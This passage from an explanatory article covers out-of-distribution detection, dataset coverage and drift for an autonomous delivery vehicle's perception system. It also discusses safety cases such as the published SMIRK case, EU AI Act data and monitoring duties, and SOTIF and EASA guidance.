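When the minimum distance τ is known, the detector can use a nearest-neighbour check with k = 1, accepting a new image if it lies within τ of any training image. This check never accepts an OOD image, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows.

The delivery company would have to know τ, though, and τ depends on images it has never seen. The detector may also need an enormous number of training images. Suppose ordinary images are spread evenly over a range of 10τ in each of 20 independent features. To accept 95% of them, the detector would need at least 3.7 × 10²¹ training images. Real images probably fill much less of the space, but the company can't calculate how much less.

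These results are consistent with the high AUROCs that detectors reach on some benchmarks. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable when the OOD images differ clearly from ordinary images in both content and style, as photographs do from handwritten digits. They leave the case of similar images open, and advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties. A company that wants a guarantee has to assume that the images missing from its dataset have such properties too. Images of wet streets at night may be too similar to images of dry streets for that assumption to hold.

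### Testing a detector against unknown gaps

Goldman and Tsotsos raise the same objection to detectors that they raise to test sets. Developers measure a detector on out-of-distribution images that somebody chose, and those images are not a representative sample of the unknown images.

Suppose the company's detector catches 90% of the pictures in every condition that the company withheld. In use, only half of the pictures the dataset doesn't cover resemble those conditions, and the detector catches 10% of the others. Its true catch rate is 50%, but the test still gives 90%. To correct the figure, the company would need a representative sample of everything the dataset lacks, and getting representative data was its original problem.

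The choice of test images can greatly change a detector's results. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) found that the detectors of the time came close to random guessing on realistic, high-dimensional images. Newer detectors do better, but their results still depend heavily on this choice.

A detector can still reveal gaps in the training set even if nobody knows its catch rate. If a person confirms that the set lacks images of wet streets at night, that gap is real, however badly the company tested the detector. Goldman and Tsotsos expect OOD detection to reduce errors by some margin, but they object that safety-critical uses require an error rate with a small uncertainty, which testing on chosen images can't provide.

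A company that gives this reply can list the gaps it has found, but it can't use the list to estimate how many remain. If new gaps turn up less and less often, there may be few left, or the detector may already have found every kind it can detect.

### What 3,000 trials without a miss can show

For a single kind of image, the company can calculate a firm bound. If a detector misses a share p of such images, the chance that it catches all of n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

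p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no misses in 3,000 trials, the miss rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. One miss would raise the bound to 0.16%.

The company has only 688 pictures of wet streets by day, so a perfect result on them would give a bound of 0.43%, provided the pictures are independent. If they come from 12 rainy days, and the detector either catches or misses all the pictures from a given day, there are only 12 trials and the bound is 22%. Either bound applies only to wet streets like those in the test, not to wet streets at night, let alone to conditions that nobody has thought of.

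Transport demands much lower failure rates. The first two columns below are figures that Goldman and Tsotsos collected, and the third applies the same formula to hours of operation:

| System | Highest acceptable failure rate per hour | Hours without failure needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| Road vehicle | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |
| Key aircraft component | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

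A fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving day and night would take 34 years to complete 300 million hours, and the streets and the software would have to stay the same throughout.

A detector's miss rate per image isn't directly comparable with a failure rate per hour, because a miss matters only in a dangerous situation. Suppose a vehicle meets a dangerous, unfamiliar scene once every 1,000 hours, and every miss then leads to a failure. At a miss rate of 0.1%, the vehicle would fail once per million hours, which is 100 times the limit for road vehicles. To meet the limit, a company would have to show a miss rate of 0.001%, which would take about 300,000 independent trials without a miss. It would also need to know how often such scenes occur.

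Rarely used safety equipment has limits per use instead. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets electrical standards, allows one failure in 1,000 uses at the second-highest of its four safety levels and one in 10,000 at the highest. 3,000 trials without a miss would be enough for the second-highest level, but again only for the kind of image tested. People can also craft inputs to get past a detector, and trials on naturally occurring images don't establish an upper limit on how often they succeed.

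### Changes that leave no trace in the images

A dataset can become out of date when the correct labels change but the images look the same, which is the reverse of covariate shift. Suppose a new traffic rule classes people on electric scooters as vehicles, so the company's detector must stop labelling them as pedestrians. The training images that label these riders as pedestrians are now wrongly labelled.

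If 2% of the images show a rider, and the model labels every rider as a pedestrian, its accuracy falls by two percentage points on the day the rule takes effect. No OOD score changes, and a batch test on the images raises no more alarms than usual. The company can find the problem only by tracking rule changes or by having people periodically label recent images under the current definitions.

Other changes do not appear in the image at all. Abrecht and colleagues note that sensor measurements are only a proxy for the things that matter on the road. If a parked van completely hides a child, the image can be identical to one taken without the child there. No calculation on the image can distinguish the two scenes, so the company needs another sensor or a rule that the vehicle slows down beside parked vans.

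Images can also get lost between the camera and the company. If the vehicles upload images over the mobile network and discard them when reception is poor, streets with poor reception will be missing from the logs, and possibly from the training set as well if the company collected it the same way. The alarm rate, and any lower bound on the uncovered share calculated from it, will then apply only to the images that arrived. The company can at least count the missing images, since a camera that takes ten frames a second should produce 36,000 an hour, and it can use the vehicle's position records to find where they were taken.

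### Slow drift and updated reference sets

Companies have good reason to update a reference set as streets and cameras change, but regular updates can hide a slow change. Suppose a lens clouds with age and raises the average OOD score by 0.01 standard deviations a month. Each month, the company compares 200 new images with 1,000 from the month before. The shift is about an eighth of the standard error, so a one-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm in about 6.5% of months, compared with 5% if nothing had changed.

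After five years, the scores have risen by 0.6 standard deviations, a shift of nearly eight standard errors from the original reference set. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold that originally flagged 5% of images would now flag about 15%. A threshold the company recalculates every month still flags about 5%.

Updating automatically brings a further risk, which Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied in 96 settings with images, text and documents. Some detectors keep a store of supposed OOD examples and add the most unusual inputs from each new batch. If a batch contains only ordinary inputs, the detector stores some of those, which makes similar ordinary inputs look more suspicious in the next batch. Let ρ be the share of wrong examples in the store, and suppose the chance that the next addition is wrong is a + bρ. If b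 is below 1, the share settles at

ρ = a / (1 − b)

Balachandran measured values of b of around 0.95. With a = 0.045, the store would end up 90% wrong.

When OOD inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the stored inputs were in fact ordinary, and AUROC fell by 0.163 on average compared with the same detector without updates. Detectors that instead store the most ordinary-looking inputs lost only 0.026. A company that adds accepted images to its reference set is doing something closer to this second method, so the danger is probably smaller.

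Never updating has a cost too. Detectors calibrated once on training data, with a target false alarm rate of 10%, flagged 19.4% of later ordinary inputs. Without labels, no method can fully solve this, because harmless drift and real OOD images can look the same. Suppose 145 of 1,000 new images look as unusual as the most unusual tenth of the old ones. There are two possible explanations:

- All 1,000 images are ordinary, and conditions have drifted slightly.
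- 950 images are ordinary, including 95 of the unusual-looking ones, and the other 50 are OOD images that look just like those 95.

To keep its false alarm rate at 10% in the first case, a detector can flag at most 100 of the 1,000 images. It can't distinguish the two cases, so in the second case it also flags at most 100 of the 145, and on average it catches no more than 69% of the OOD images.

Balachandran's remedy for self-updating detectors is to compare every candidate for the store with a reference set that never changes. With this rule, the share of wrong examples never exceeded about 11% in the main experiments. The delivery company can similarly keep its original reference set permanently and compare new images with both the original and the latest version. If a batch matches last month's images but not the original ones, the images have changed gradually, and people can label a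 sample to find out whether the change matters.

### Systems that cannot stop on an alarm

Even a correct alarm may not prevent harm. Goldman and Tsotsos note that many products cannot safely shut down when they receive an OOD input, such as a self-driving car on a highway, which can't pause its perception until the images resemble the training data again. The small delivery vehicle can usually stop safely, but not on a tram line or in the middle of a junction.

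Methods that wait for several images can respond too late to a nearby obstacle. Sämann and Gross averaged their scores over ten seconds of driving, during which a car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres. Such an average comes too late for an obstacle 50 metres ahead, though it is useful for finding gaps in a dataset overnight.

Hodge and colleagues say that, before deployment, developers should specify the immediate response to an alert. A vehicle might slow down, rely on a different sensor or alert a remote operator to get help. A second camera is a poor backup on a wet night because it records the same reflections as the first, and a second model trained on the same pictures has the same gap in its training data. Radar doesn't depend on street lighting, but the company would have to test separately whether radar can detect pedestrians well enough for the vehicle to keep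 moving.

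## Using the checks as evidence of safety and legal compliance

Before the delivery company puts its vehicles on the street, it may have to convince an outside assessor that they are safe enough. Engineers usually do this with a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence and a structured chain of arguments. It starts from a claim about the whole system, such as that the vehicle does not expose pedestrians to unacceptable risk. The company divides that claim into narrower ones until it can support each with a test result, an analysis or a record. The safety case needs approval before deployment, and the company has to keep it up to date for as long as the vehicles run.

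### Claims that the checks can support

One such claim is that the training data cover the intended domain. Hodge and colleagues list four properties to argue for: completeness (the data cover the domain), relevance (they contain nothing from outside it), accuracy (collection and processing introduced no unintended shift) and balance (the proportions suit the purpose). The missing wet nights make the company's dataset incomplete, and the leftover motorway pictures make it partly irrelevant. Counting the training images for each written condition can support the claim of completeness, but alarms can only be evidence against it.

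The company must also claim that it will notice when new images differ from the training data. Hodge and colleagues want developers to set a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". For example, the company could require its detector to flag at least 80% of the withheld wet-street pictures and at most 1% of ordinary pictures from new streets. Meeting this requirement would be evidence for the company's claim because a detector could fail it.

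A vehicle can meet such a target and still be unsafe. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat a detector's recall or accuracy as a measure of safety, because a system that works 99% of the time can still cause serious harm in the remaining 1%. The company therefore has to justify its 80% and 1% figures by the consequences of a miss or a false alarm.

Finally, the company has to claim that it has planned a response to each alarm. The plan should cover what the vehicle does immediately, how the company assesses the alarm, and how it corrects the cause. If the company confirms that wet nights are missing from the training set, its coverage claim is false and the safety case no longer supports driving on wet nights. The company then has to fill the gap or narrow the domain, and update the safety case to match.

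In the lifecycle that Hodge and colleagues describe, these checks begin well before deployment. Developers set the detector's requirements when they specify the system, look for gaps while they collect data, and compare candidate models by how well they cover the domain. They can also make release conditional on how often OOD inputs occur. If a check at any of these stages gives a bad result, developers can return to the specification.

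### SMIRK, a published safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for the pedestrian recognition part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. They followed AMLAS, a University of York method that calls for 34 documents, from the system's safety requirements to the results of its final tests.

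They kept the domain very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an autoencoder reconstructs the part of the image around the pedestrian. The system rejects the detection if the reconstruction error is above 0.004. Otherwise it checks the detection against a few common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly, and brakes if the detection passes.

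An alarm from the autoencoder prevents automatic braking. Borg and colleagues chose this response after a hazard analysis. Missing a pedestrian is the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake. Needless emergency braking can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The autoencoder is meant to stop the car from braking for things like traffic cones. It cannot help when the network overlooks a pedestrian, because it runs only after the network detects something.

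Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a strange object changed the reconstruction error too little to be detected, so they switched to the area around the detected object. The published tests do not include night or fog. They also turned the check off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it was unreliable.

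The simulator offered eight pedestrian figures and five geometric shapes. Borg and colleagues used three adult figures and a cylinder for development. A separate team ran the final test on a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid, none of which appeared in the development data. The results on these 208,884 images were:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With autoencoder |
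|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The autoencoder rejected every cube and pyramid, and without it the system would have exceeded the limit on false detections. But it raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. Of the 2,762 correct detections it rejected, 2,546 showed the construction worker.

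Road workers belong to SMIRK's intended domain, but the training set contained none. These alarms were correct in that they revealed this gap. The planned response to them was still wrong, because the system would not have braked for a real person.

This affected the worker more severely than the averages in the table show. All the rejections occurred within 50 metres. The three figures went through the same scenarios, so each should appear in about 29,000 images within that distance, which puts the miss rate for the worker at about 9%, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but not for the worker. Their log of known errors includes distant children, partly hidden pedestrians and objects at close range, but not the worker.

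Another problem, in the last row of the table, is that the test report allows 3% of five-image sequences to have more than one miss, while the written requirement allows only 1%. With the autoencoder, 2.3% of sequences failed, so SMIRK met the limit in the report but not the one in its own requirements.

In tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for a geometric shape. However, only four of the 25 scenarios featured the construction worker. If SMIRK failed in one out of ten approaches to the construction worker, it would still have a 66% chance of passing all four.

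The safety case also does not establish how the detector would behave outside the simulator. The background hardly varied apart from moving clouds, and every object other than a pedestrian was one of five shapes. The tests therefore show that the autoencoder can reject simple shapes, but not that it meets the much broader requirement to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. That requirement also sets no limit on how many real pedestrians the autoencoder may reject.

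The evidence for coverage has a similar weakness. Borg and colleagues compared the ages and sexes of their figures with Swedish accident statistics, but only for the development and test data combined. The development data alone contain no children. Outsiders can find these problems because Borg and colleagues published their requirements, data and results in detail, which many companies would not do.

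### Binding duties in EU law

Under the EU's AI Act, the training, validation and test sets for high-risk AI systems must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page. They must also be as complete and free of errors as possible, and take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system.

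The article requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data represent, identify gaps that prevent compliance, and work out how to address them. An audit by written condition and a record of investigated alarms are natural evidence for this. The article doesn't mention OOD detection, give a number for "sufficiently", or require statistical proof that the data are representative.

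Article 10 also allows developers to meet the data requirements through a combination of datasets. Read literally, this might let a company count a condition that appears only in its test set, such as the road workers in SMIRK. An assessor should therefore check what the training set contains on its own.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, explains that the technical standards and the national systems for checking compliance were late. The original date was 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives two new dates:

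- 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as biometric identification.
- 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which lists EU laws on product safety.

The Act also requires monitoring after sale. The original wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, requires providers of high-risk systems to actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to evaluate whether the system still complies. The European Commission's *Recital 155* explains that this should let providers learn from experience and correct problems in time. The 2026 amendment revised the monitoring rules, so companies should work from the new wording.

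An alarm log would fit this purpose well, but the article concerns performance, so the company would also need labelled samples from its logs.

Whether Article 10 binds the delivery company depends on how the Act classifies the vehicle and which product laws apply to it. The company should settle this with a lawyer before treating the article as its legal standard. Either way, it can use the article's criteria to review its data.

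### Standards and guidance

An ISO standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. The most relevant one here for road vehicles is ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), which was still a draft when Borg and colleagues used it. SOTIF covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, such as when a model fails to recognise a pedestrian on a wet night. The older ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a camera that stops working.

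Under SOTIF, developers first test the hazardous scenarios they know about and then search for unknown ones. They add any they find to the known scenarios, then assess and test them. Developers can use a confirmed alarm about wet nights in this process. SOTIF also has developers estimate how likely the vehicle is to meet the hazardous scenarios that remain unknown, but they cannot do this from the alarm rate alone.

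The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed guidance on operational domains and OOD monitoring. Developers define an operational domain for the whole system and a separate operational design domain for its AI part, and they must be able to trace one to the other. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework sets high-level objectives but gives only limited guidance on how to do this. EASA's *CoDANN II*, a report written with the company Daedalean, includes OOD inputs in its safety assessment and discusses runtime monitoring for a system that detects other aircraft.

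EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. Its proposal NPA 2025-07 gives technical guidance on meeting the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, publishing the proposal for consultation was the first step of the rulemaking task, so the proposal itself created no legal duties.

### What an assessor should ask to see

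An assessor can pick one alarm, such as the first wet street at night, and follow it through the company's records. The following six should exist:

1. The domain specification, with a limit for each condition, the way a program measures it, and the date of each change. The assessor should compare it with a count of the training images alone, and ask about every empty cell.
2. The data splits by source. For the delivery company, this is a list of the streets and days in the training, test and reference sets. It should show how many separate sources each set contains and how the company searched for near-duplicates.
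3. The reference set, with the share of each condition in it and the dates on which people took the pictures. If the company has updated the set, it should still have the original.
4. The reasons for the threshold. These include the target false alarm rate, the share of pictures missed in each withheld condition, and an explanation of why both are acceptable given what the vehicle does after an alarm. The assessor should check that the limits in the test report match the written requirements.
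5. The alarm log, including alarms that the company dismissed. Each entry needs the vehicle, the time, the score, the result of the domain check, the cause and the response. The log should also state how many images the detector checked and how many never arrived. If it contains no alarms at all, the assessor can ask the company to run some withheld pictures through the detector to show that it still works.
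6. The record of data added in response. It should link each confirmed gap to the new pictures, the streets they came from, the retest on streets set aside for that purpose, and the new version of the safety case. If the company decided to narrow the domain or to leave a gap open, the record should give the reason and the name of the person who approved it.
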